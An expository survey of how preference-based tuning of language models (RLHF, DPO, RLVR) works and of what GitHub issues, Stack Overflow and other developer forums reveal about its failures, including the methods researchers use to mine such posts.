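# What developer forums and issue trackers show about failures in preference-based tuning of language models

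## How preference-based tuning works and where its users report trouble

Preference-based tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This model may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers then turn it into an assistant through a series of shorter stages called post-training, which includes preference tuning. The best-known form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

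Many people who run this training rely on free software libraries and ask for help in public when a run goes wrong. Their questions and bug reports show where the method breaks in practice. This evidence is indirect, because no published study seems to have mined posts about preference tuning alone. It comes instead from broader studies, the libraries' bug trackers and controlled experiments. It therefore matters whether a complaint concerns preference tuning itself, software it shares with other kinds of training, or a related method that uses no preferences.

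### From example answers to a reward model

Most later work starts from the three-step recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 training prompts, far less data than the base model was trained on. Even so, the contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

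The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model reads a prompt followed by a good answer and learns to predict the answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Before training, code called the chat template turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every later stage relies on the same formatting. The software also masks the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate users' questions. A mistake in the template or the mask doesn't necessarily stop a run, because the result is still a valid sequence of tokens.

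The second step requires collecting pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator only has to mark one answer as better. That answer becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected".

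Lambert, in *Preference Data*, stresses that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Some early projects asked annotators for a grade on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a win or loss for training. Human judgements are expensive, so many teams use another model as the judge or build the pairs automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

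The pairs then serve to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward of 3 in a training log means little by itself.

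Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In practice, developers take the SFT model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, usually read at the last token of the answer. The code has to find that token among the padding that makes all sequences in a batch the same length. Lambert remarks that the loss is quite simple to implement and that most of the difficulty is in the surrounding data handling.

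### Reinforcement learning, or DPO in its place

In the third step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

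The model under training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and generated answers. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

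The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well, or to give only a few high-scoring answers.

Tuning with reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The software draws prompts, has the model generate answers (each one a "rollout"), scores them, calculates each answer's probability under both the current model and the reference model, updates the current model's parameters and starts again. The classic algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also trains a value function to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function and instead compares each answer with others to the same prompt. A PPO run may have to coordinate four models: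 the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the loop. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, breaks their derivation into four moves. First, the penalised goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

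The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. The second move is to solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Third, put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, both answers share the same prompt, and so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, as the fourth move, is a loss that needs only the pairs and two models:

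$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho_w - \log\rho_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of recorded pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The ratio $\rho_w = \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the chosen answer's probability relative to the reference, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss falls when $\rho_w$ rises relative to $\rho_l$. When the trained model starts as a copy of the reference, both logarithms are zero and the loss begins at $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers that pair's loss only to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less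 likely, which is one of the reported failures of DPO.

DPO replaces both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and the model generates no text during training. That makes DPO much easier to run, but it can still go wrong, and a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment) produces no error message. The paper appeared in May 2023, and by Lambert's account no influential model used the method until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

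### Preference tuning and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop but scores the model's answers with an automatic check. For example, when the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it writes out its working, and a short program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct answer, 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of automatic tests. RLVR is used to train the "reasoning" models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

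| Part of the process | RLHF with PPO or GRPO | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template, usually an SFT stage | yes | yes | yes |
| Preference pairs | to fit the reward model | as training data | no |
| Separate reward model | yes | no | usually no |
| Reference model | yes | yes | often dropped |
| Rollouts from a generation engine | yes | no | yes |
| Distributed-training software | yes | yes | yes |

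RLHF with reinforcement learning therefore shares more running code with RLVR than with DPO. When a bug report mentions GRPO, readers can't tell from that alone whether the reward came from a preference model or a checking program, though this may not matter if the fault is in generating rollouts. Faults in handling chosen and rejected answers occur only in preference tuning.

Preference tuning and training on verifiable rewards can overlap. If a program picks the correct solution as "chosen" and a developer trains on the pair with DPO, the training is still preference tuning, even though the judgement is verifiable. DeepSeek R1's final stage combined preference-based and verifiable rewards in one run.

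### The software under a single run

*Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) divides a reinforcement-learning library into a generator, which produces and scores answers, and a trainer, which updates the model. The user sees one command, but it relies on at least two layers of software, and usually three when the model generates its own answers.

The top layer is the tuning library, which contains the loss functions, the data handling and the training loop. TRL comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. verl comes from ByteDance. OpenRLHF is one of the older libraries built for RLHF, and LLaMA-Factory is a general fine-tuning toolkit. Within these libraries, some methods are better maintained than others. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* lists SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and the related method RLOO as stable, while its *TRL* overview marks PPO,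 the algorithm used in the original recipe, as experimental.

The library runs on top of a distributed-training layer, which splits a model too large for one graphics processor (GPU) across several and can move part of the load into ordinary memory. DeepSpeed and PyTorch's FSDP are common choices, and NVIDIA's Megatron is common for the largest models. According to Griggs and Moritz's comparison, OpenRLHF runs on DeepSpeed and verl runs on FSDP or Megatron. TRL uses Hugging Face's own trainer, which can call DeepSpeed.

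The third layer is a generation engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which produces rollouts much faster than training code can. Online methods use this layer, though DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't need it, and the trainer has to pass the new weights to the engine after an update. The trainer and engine versions also have to be compatible. Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* guide, in a July 2026 copy, restricts TRL to vLLM 0.16.0 through 0.24.0. Even with compatible versions and identical weights, the trainer and engine can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token because they use different low-level routines and numerical precision.

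A fault in a lower layer can affect every library that calls the faulty routine. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case to a September 2024 change in DeepSpeed. When a batch of examples does not fit into memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to adjust the parameters) and then makes one update. The change broke this process for runs that kept the optimizer, the part that makes the update, in CPU memory. Only the first micro-batch's gradients reached the optimizer, and the rest were lost without an error message. TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory all inherited the fault in that configuration. verl was unaffected because it did not use DeepSpeed.

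Limozin and colleagues measured the damage in supervised fine-tuning, so this is evidence about software the two methods share, not about preference tuning itself. But the routine passes on gradients the same way whichever loss produced them, so a DPO run with the same settings would presumably have lost gradients too.

Faults also spread when developers copy existing practice. The same researchers found a second bug in OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl, so switching among these libraries would not have helped. The code averaged the loss incorrectly over answers of different lengths. The researchers trace this error to habits from base-model training, where it makes no difference because every batch holds the same number of tokens.

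### Where users take their problems

GitHub issues are the reports most closely tied to the code. Each library has a public tracker, and a typical bug report gives the software versions, hardware, configuration, steps to reproduce the problem and error trace. Maintainers reply, add labels and may link a pull request with a fix. Trackers also contain feature requests and questions, and an issue may be closed without a fix. Users tend to report a bug to the library they were using when they encountered it, so one DeepSpeed bug can appear in several trackers under different descriptions.

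By September 2025, Griggs and Moritz had counted about 2,000 issues for TRL, 1,500 for verl and 700 for OpenRLHF. They offer the numbers as a rough sign of adoption, which is safer than reading them as a measure of trouble. Users filed verl's 1,500 issues in ten months, during a rush into reinforcement learning, while TRL had been out for more than two and a half years. The totals also don't separate preference tuning from SFT or RLVR.

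Stack Overflow, the general question site for programmers, favours narrow questions with a code excerpt and an error message. Readers vote on the answers, and the asker can accept one. The Hugging Face forums allow looser questions, such as why a reward curve stays flat or what value of $\beta$ to try. Hugging Face also attaches a discussion page to each model it hosts, where users raise issues specific to that model, such as a chat template that looks wrong or answers that never end.

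Posters on the OpenAI developer forum mostly tune models through a hosted service. They can describe the data file, job settings and error messages, but cannot inspect the service's training code. Reddit users trade recipes, hardware advice and accounts of failed runs, usually with less technical detail and no accepted answer to show whether the advice worked. Several open-source projects also give quick help on chat servers, in short exchanges that rely on a lot of unstated context. Most of these exchanges don't appear in search results, and researchers find them hard to collect.

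Users of all these venues more often report failures that produce output they can paste. A crash produces an error trace, which shows them which project's tracker to use. When a run finishes but yields a slightly worse model, the user has little to report and may blame the data or the settings. The DeepSpeed fault was of this second kind. Limozin and colleagues found it by running the same training in two independent libraries and comparing the results.

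## How posts and issues are turned into evidence

Software-engineering researchers have mined developers' questions and bug reports for more than a decade, and most follow a similar routine. They choose forums or issue trackers, collect posts on their subject, remove noise, sort the remaining posts into topics, and measure which topics draw attention and which go unanswered. Each step leaves something out, which affects how far the results can be trusted.

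### What researchers have mined so far

As of early December 2026, there is no known study devoted to posts about RLHF or DPO. The closest is *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), which mainly examines which published reinforcement-learning methods reach the libraries people train with, but also checks which failures users report. Pan collected the 7,075 issues and discussions that users had opened since January 2025 in seven libraries (verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL) and searched them for words connected with thirteen known training failures. The search matched 648 threads. One reader checked the title and opening post of each and counted the thread only if the poster had seen the failure in an actual run. Most of the matches were bugs, usage questions or feature requests, and 48 threads remained.

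The reader also checked a random sample of 250 threads from outside the matches and found no failure reports. A true rate of about 1.2% could still produce that result. At that rate, the other 6,427 threads would contain about 77 missed reports, more than the search found. Pan treats the counts as lower bounds.

The 48 reports concern reinforcement learning on language models in general, and Pan did not separate runs with a preference-based reward from runs with verifiable rewards. All thirteen failures come from work on reinforcement-learning methods, so the search had no pattern for problems specific to DPO, such as the chosen answer becoming less likely during training.

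Two older studies of reinforcement learning are less relevant because neither covers human preferences or reward models. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) draws on 329 Stack Overflow posts and 432 closed GitHub issues about four libraries that were not built for language models. *muPRL* (2024) draws on 43 code repositories that use Stable-Baselines3, another library not built for language models.

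### Choosing venues and selecting posts

*What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (Asgari, Panichella and colleagues, 2025) reports enough numbers for a reader to follow the whole process. It covers the problems of people who build AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and calls other software. These developers mostly use finished models rather than tune them, so the study is relevant here for its method. The researchers took questions from Stack Overflow and failure reports from the issue trackers of 18 agent projects.

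Stack Overflow users label their own questions with up to five tags, but few subjects have one tag that everybody uses. Researchers therefore start from an obvious seed tag, list all the tags that appear alongside it, and keep those that pass two tests:

$$\text{relevance}(t) = \frac{\text{posts with both } t \text{ and the seed tag}}{\text{all posts with } t} \qquad \text{significance}(t) = \frac{\text{posts with both } t \text{ and the seed tag}}{\text{all posts with the seed tag}}$$

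*Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (Saed, Alam and Roy, 2026) shows why both relevance and significance are necessary. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its separate owners. Its seed tag had only 164 posts. Half of the posts tagged "pysyft", a library for this kind of training, also carried the seed tag, and they made up 11% of the 164. The tag "metadata-repository" had a relevance of 33%, but only because one of its three posts was about federated learning. The tag "pytorch" appeared on 17% of the seed posts, but only 0.12% of PyTorch questions were about federated learning. With cut-offs of 20% for relevance and 10% for significance, the researchers kept "pysyft", dropped the other two tags, and ended with 495 posts.

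Asgari and colleagues started with 1,379 questions tagged "agent", reviewed the 1,047 tags that accompanied it and chose 15, which gave them 4,783 posts. They removed 740 questions that had come up under more than one tag and another 1,172 from before June 2021, when GitHub Copilot appeared. They then added 530 accepted answers to the remaining 2,871 questions and discarded posts about other kinds of agent, including reinforcement-learning agents trained with PPO. Questions about PPO might have been useful for a study of RLHF.

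Asgari and colleagues were left with 3,191 items, which they describe as questions with accepted answers. The arithmetic shows that the total combines questions and accepted answers, and about 83% of the questions have no accepted answer.

Issue trackers use labels instead of tags. Studies commonly select only closed issues that are labeled "bug" and linked to a merged pull request, as *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) does. This gives confirmed bugs with described symptoms and a known fix, but it leaves out unsolved problems.

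Before sorting posts automatically, researchers usually remove code, web links and common words, and reduce the remaining words to their base forms. This could be a problem for studying preference tuning, because much of the useful information in a question about a failed DPO run may be in the configuration and the log, which the cleaning removes if the poster formatted them as code.

### How many posts to read

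Nobody is going to read the 64,098 issues that Asgari and colleagues gathered from GitHub, so researchers check a sample by hand. They usually set its size with Cochran's formula:

$$n_0 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

Here $z = 1.96$ corresponds to 95% confidence and $e$ is the margin of error, 5 percentage points. The share of posts with some property, $p$, is unknown in advance, so researchers put in 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of posts. For a collection of $N$ items, a correction reduces the number:

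$$n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N} = \frac{384.16}{1 + 383.16/3191} \approx 343$$

So 343 items were enough for Stack Overflow. The GitHub collection was twenty times larger and needed only 39 more, 382 in all.

The 5-point margin applies to a simple random sample, but Asgari and colleagues set a quota for each topic and, within each topic, favoured posts that the topic model had assigned with high confidence. Human reviewers were therefore less likely to read low-confidence posts, which are the most likely to be in the wrong topic. As a result, the check probably underestimates the share of misassigned posts.

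The margin also applies only to the whole sample. The reliability and evaluation topic, one of seven, had a quota of 33 posts, so its margin would be about 16 percentage points even with random selection. The study reports a share of 9.09% for one of its subtopics, which is three posts.

### Sorting posts into topics

The oldest way to find out what posts are about is open coding. Two or more people read posts one at a time, describe each problem in a few words and gradually merge the descriptions into categories. To do this for *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) went through 4,341 posts and pieces of code by hand and found 1,268 usable bugs in AI agents. Human readers can recognise the same fault under different descriptions, but they are slow, and their categories depend on what they already know.

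Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is the usual automatic method for finding topics in posts. It ignores word order and treats each post as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of words with probabilities. The algorithm looks for the topics that best account for the words in the collection. Researchers choose the number of topics themselves, commonly with a coherence score that is high when a topic's main words tend to occur together. Asgari and colleagues tried every number from 5 to 20, three times each, and seven scored best. Five, six and eight scored nearly as well, so two of the researchers made the final choice by reading posts.

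LDA groups posts by shared vocabulary, so it can separate reports of the same fault that users describe differently and combine reports of unrelated faults that involve the same product. The 13 GitHub topics in the agent study include one for breakages in LangChain, a popular agent library, and another for error traces. The first groups issues by product and the second by what the user pasted, and neither helps much in identifying causes. Posts about preference tuning might produce a "TRL" topic and an "out of memory" topic for the same reason.

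BERTopic tries to group posts by meaning. A neural network turns each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together. A second program compresses these lists to a few numbers each, a third looks for dense clusters, and the words most typical of each cluster become its label. Researchers largely control the number of topics by setting the minimum cluster size. Posts that fit no cluster go into an outlier group numbered −1.

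Saed and colleagues inspected their outlier group, judged that it had a common theme and reported it as an ordinary topic, although the algorithm had put those posts together only because they belonged to no cluster. They also report nine topics from 495 Stack Overflow posts, with a minimum cluster size of 210. That minimum allows at most two clusters, so the published settings can't have produced those nine topics.

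Language models can now do the sorting directly. In *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries*, Tsakpinis, Raube and Pretschner (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B extract topics from 1,776 survey answers by maintainers of Python packages, then merge topics that meant the same thing. Over 30 repeated runs, the topics matched by up to 88% in wording and 92% in meaning. A panel of 23 experts judged that 77–78% of the topics met all the quality criteria, though the experts agreed with each other only moderately.

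The known errors of language models differ from those of the older methods. A language model may name a topic in words that appear nowhere in the posts, switch between broad and narrow topics, or merge unrelated topics because it lacks the context to tell them apart. Repeating the run exposes unstable results but not a mistake the model makes every time. The survey answers averaged fewer than 100 characters, so the result may not hold for a bug report with several pages of logs.

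A more limited use is to have the model label items using categories that people have already worked out. Islam and colleagues did this for about one cent per item and reported results comparable to manual labelling. At that price, labelling all 7,075 of Pan's threads would cost about $70, leaving little reason to rely on a keyword search. For the Hugging Face forum posts, the evidence for accuracy is a little weaker than it looks, because the reviewer who settled the correct labels had already seen the model's answers, which may have influenced the decision.

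### Whether two coders agree

If two people label the same posts, some of their agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, $p_o$, is the share of posts that both coders label alike, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose coders A and B sort 100 issues by whether they concern preference tuning:

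| | B: preference tuning | B: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **A: preference tuning** | 20 | 10 |
| **A: something else** | 5 | 65 |

Annotators A and B agree on 85 of 100 items. A chose "preference tuning" 30% of the time and B 25%, so the agreement rate expected by chance is $0.30 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.60$. Kappa is then $(0.85 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or about 0.63. Researchers commonly call agreement substantial when kappa is above 0.6 and almost perfect when it is above 0.8.

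The same 85% agreement can mean much less when the subject is rare. Suppose both coders mark 2 posts as being about preference tuning and both reject 83, while A alone marks 8 and B alone marks 7. Chance agreement rises to 0.83 and kappa drops to 0.13, because the coders hardly agree on which posts are about preference tuning. A study of preference tuning within a general tracker could easily have this problem, so it should report kappa for the rare category as well as raw agreement.

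Asgari and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for their Stack Overflow topics and 0.92 for GitHub. Islam and colleagues measured kappa at eleven points during labelling and discussed disagreements after each. Agreement was slight at the start, moderate after 30% of the posts, and between 0.93 and 1.00 at the end. The final figures show that the two coders had learned to apply the labels in the same way, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might apply them less consistently. Kappa also doesn't show that a label is right, since both coders may accept a poster's mistaken diagnosis. Pan's failure counts come from a single reader, so they have no agreement figure.

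### Measuring popularity and difficulty

Once posts have topics, researchers compare the topics with a few standard measures.

| Measure | Definition | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Views | how often people have opened the question's page | older questions have had longer to collect views |
| Score | votes for a question minus votes against it | specialised questions have few voters |
| Share without an accepted answer | questions for which the asker has not marked an answer as accepted | some askers get a working answer and never mark it |
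| Median time to an accepted answer | the middle waiting time among questions that have one | unanswered questions drop out |
| Median time to close | the middle time from opening to closing an issue | open issues drop out, and some closures involve no fix |

Studies often combine the measures into one difficulty score. Asgari and colleagues divide each measure by its average over all topics, then take the mean of the results. Their hardest topic is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents for the model to use. In this topic, 88.4% of questions have no accepted answer, compared with an average of 82.8%, and the median wait is 87.4 hours, compared with 38.9. The ratios are 1.07 and 2.25, so the difficulty score is 1.66. Installation problems, the most popular topic, score 0.62.

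Nearly all of that difference comes from the waiting times. Across the seven topics, the share of questions without an accepted answer only varies from 77% to 88%, while the median wait varies more than sevenfold. The median wait for the hardest topic is calculated from at most three dozen accepted answers, because so few of its questions have one.

Time to close can mislead even more. In the agent trackers, issues about enforcing policies and templates took a median of 2.2 days to close, but 45% were still open, with a median age of 254 days. The LangChain breakages took a median of 98 days to close, yet fewer than 1% remained open. A researcher who looked only at closing times would conclude that the policy and template issues were easier to resolve, even though a much larger share of them stayed open. The usual remedy is to report the open share beside the median. Survival analysis, a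 statistical method for waiting times that haven't ended yet, would go further by counting an issue open for 254 days as having lasted at least that long.

### Who posts and what a search misses

Public posts come from people who use public software and are willing to describe their problems. Pan read 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that only four name one of the seven libraries as their training system. Most of the others used in-house systems, whose bug reports outsiders can't see. Outsiders also can't see advice given in chat groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner account of training with verifiable rewards, describes knowledge of failures as scattered across GitHub issues, blog posts and "threads that scroll away". Researchers usually respond by combining several venues, and some add interviews or surveys. Agreement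 between venues is more convincing than a large number of reports from one, though the same people can be absent from two public venues.

Keyword searches miss posts that describe a symptom without the technical term, and pick up posts that use the term for something else. On a programming site, "alignment" is more likely to mean the layout of a page than the behaviour of a model. Pan searched the library threads for 726 distinctive method names and found 23 of them, but only 13 referred to the paper in question. Researchers can remove false matches by reading them. To estimate how many posts the search missed, they have to read a random sample of the posts that didn't match, as Pan did, and the sample needs to be large if the subject is rare.

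A program can easily remove duplicates of a question that turned up under several tags. It's harder to recognise when differently worded reports describe the same fault, such as the DeepSpeed bug. Linking each report to the code change that fixed the fault solves this for repaired bugs. For the rest, counting reports can overstate the number of faults.

A specialised subject may also have too few posts for these statistics to be useful. If Pan's 48 failure reports were the whole population, the corrected formula would require a sample of 43, and it would be simpler to read them all. Small collections are better reported as counts than as percentages. Researchers can also broaden the subject until they have enough posts, but some findings may then not apply to the original subject.

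### The decline of Stack Overflow

Most of these methods were developed on data from Stack Overflow, which now receives few new questions. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), users posted 207,169 questions in March 2014 (the busiest month), 109,120 in November 2022 (when ChatGPT came out), and 969 in September 2026. Yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025. Recent figures depend on the query date. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions and KIberblick reports 1,705. Neither count includes deleted questions, so a study should at least record the date of its copy of the data.

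Chatbots are an obvious cause of the decline. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points out that chatbots are not the only cause, since the decline began well before 2022 and the site's moderators went on strike in 2023. Whatever the cause, the timing limits the evidence on preference tuning. DPO appeared in May 2023, so nearly all possible questions about it fall in the years when people were leaving the site.

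The people who remain are also different. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) summarises a study by Du and colleagues of seven sites in the wider Stack Exchange network. Where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while the committed regulars barely changed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. The remaining questions have also become harder, according to research cited in Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat's *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026).

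The share of questions without an accepted answer rises both when questions are harder and when there are fewer experts to answer them, so comparisons across years are unreliable. Asgari and colleagues conclude that AI agents are an unusually difficult subject partly because 82.6% of the questions lack an accepted answer, compared with 52.0% for mobile development and 48.2% for security. The mobile and security figures come from studies published in 2016, when the site received more than two million questions a year. Some of the gap may reflect changes in the site since then. Comparing subjects over the same months would avoid this problem.

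Many researchers now add other venues. Islam and colleagues included the Hugging Face forums because developers increasingly take their questions to chatbots. For reinforcement learning on language models, issue trackers are now the obvious source. The seven libraries Pan studied received about 330 issues and discussions a month, roughly a third of what Stack Overflow received for all of programming in September 2026. But an issue has no accepted answer, so researchers have to judge from the thread whether the advice helped.

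## What people ask on forums and question sites

Researchers have sorted tens of thousands of forum questions about language models, but the four main studies of Stack Overflow, the OpenAI forum and Hugging Face have no category for preference tuning. Most people who post there build applications on finished models. Roughly 3% to 8% of their questions concern fine-tuning of any kind, and nearly all the examples in the studies are about supervised fine-tuning. An older study of reinforcement learning in games and simulations contains more about rewards, because its researchers also asked developers about problems that seldom appear in posts.

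### Rewards in games and simulations

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error, for example by playing a game repeatedly to collect points. RLHF took the PPO algorithm from this field. In *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023) collected 3,083 Stack Overflow posts on the subject, written between 2009 and 2022, and kept the 927 with an accepted answer. Four people with experience building such programs labelled the posts by open coding, with two people reading each post. They rejected 57 as irrelevant or too general and sorted the rest into 21 kinds of challenge. The posts are now old, and they concern game-playing and simulated agents rather than language models.

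Nearly half of the posts (48.9%) are about reinforcement learning itself, and 22.6% are about its software libraries. The others concern the neural network, general programming mistakes, or running a program on several processors. The most common challenge is comprehension (28.6%), such as not knowing what a symbol in a published algorithm stands for. API usage, or how to call a library's functions, is second (14.8%). Design problems are third (11.2%), where the poster wants advice on turning a task such as mini-golf into a reinforcement-learning problem.

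Posters asked mostly about Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each possible action. PPO accounts for 2.6% of the questions about algorithms. The keyword "ppo" matches 117 posts, but some may match only because of words such as "support" and "suppose".

Questions about parallel processing waited longest for an accepted answer. Within that group, questions about using several processors waited more than a year on average. But the whole group makes up only 1.5% of the posts, or about 13, so a few very late answers could produce that average. Among questions about reinforcement learning itself, those about hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, waited longest. In one of these, the loss kept rising because the poster had given distant rewards the same weight as immediate ones. Morovati and colleagues suggest that such questions take longer because the person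 answering may have to run the program. The same would apply to a question about $\beta$ or the learning rate in DPO, and the person answering would also need the poster's data and a large GPU.

The researchers then gathered 2,531 email addresses of contributors to related GitHub projects, and 65 developers answered a survey that asked whether they had faced each challenge.

| Challenge | Share of posts | Share of respondents who had faced it |
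|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 28.6% | 48% |
| API usage | 14.8% | 38% |
| Design problem | 11.2% | 75% |
| Environment (the game or simulation) | 1.6% | 83% |

A post usually counts towards one challenge, while a respondent could report all 21, so it makes more sense to compare the order of the challenges in the two columns than their figures. API usage ranks second in the posts but is among the three challenges that respondents reported least. Problems with the environment are rare in the posts but rank near the top of the survey. Reward problems rank first in the survey, at 86%.

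Experience explains some of this, since most respondents had worked in the field for at least a year, while many posters were beginners who wanted a term explained. The selection of posts probably matters too, because the researchers left out the questions with no accepted answer, which were about 70% of those on the subject. If reward problems are hard to solve from a short description, this would have removed many of them.

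Morovati and colleagues put questions about how to code a reward under "reward" but questions about how to formulate one under "comprehension", so the "reward" category leaves out some of the questions about rewards.

More than half of the respondents who had faced reward problems rated them as major or critical. They generally rated API problems as easy to fix, even though API questions had some of the longest waits for answers on Stack Overflow. A long wait therefore doesn't reliably show that a problem is hard to fix.

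Developers in this field usually write the reward themselves. One poster wanted to teach a program to play Flappy Bird but didn't know how to detect from the screen whether the bird had scored or died. Hand-written rewards like this are closer to verifiable rewards than to the learned rewards of RLHF. The survey can't show how often reward models fail, but it shows that a problem most practitioners have met can be hard to find in a collection of answered questions.

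### Questions from people who use OpenAI's models

The largest studies of questions about language models cover people who use models hosted by OpenAI. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (2024), collected 29,057 posts from the OpenAI developer forum, up to June 2024, and read a random sample of 2,364. They sorted the challenges into 26 categories. The largest, at 17.0%, is integrating a model into the poster's own application.

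Fine-tuning makes up 6.7% of the challenges. Posters ask how many passes to make over the training data, how to get a tuned model to answer in a fixed format, and whether they can continue training a model they have already tuned. These questions are about supervised fine-tuning because OpenAI didn't offer preference tuning through its service until December 2024, when it added DPO.

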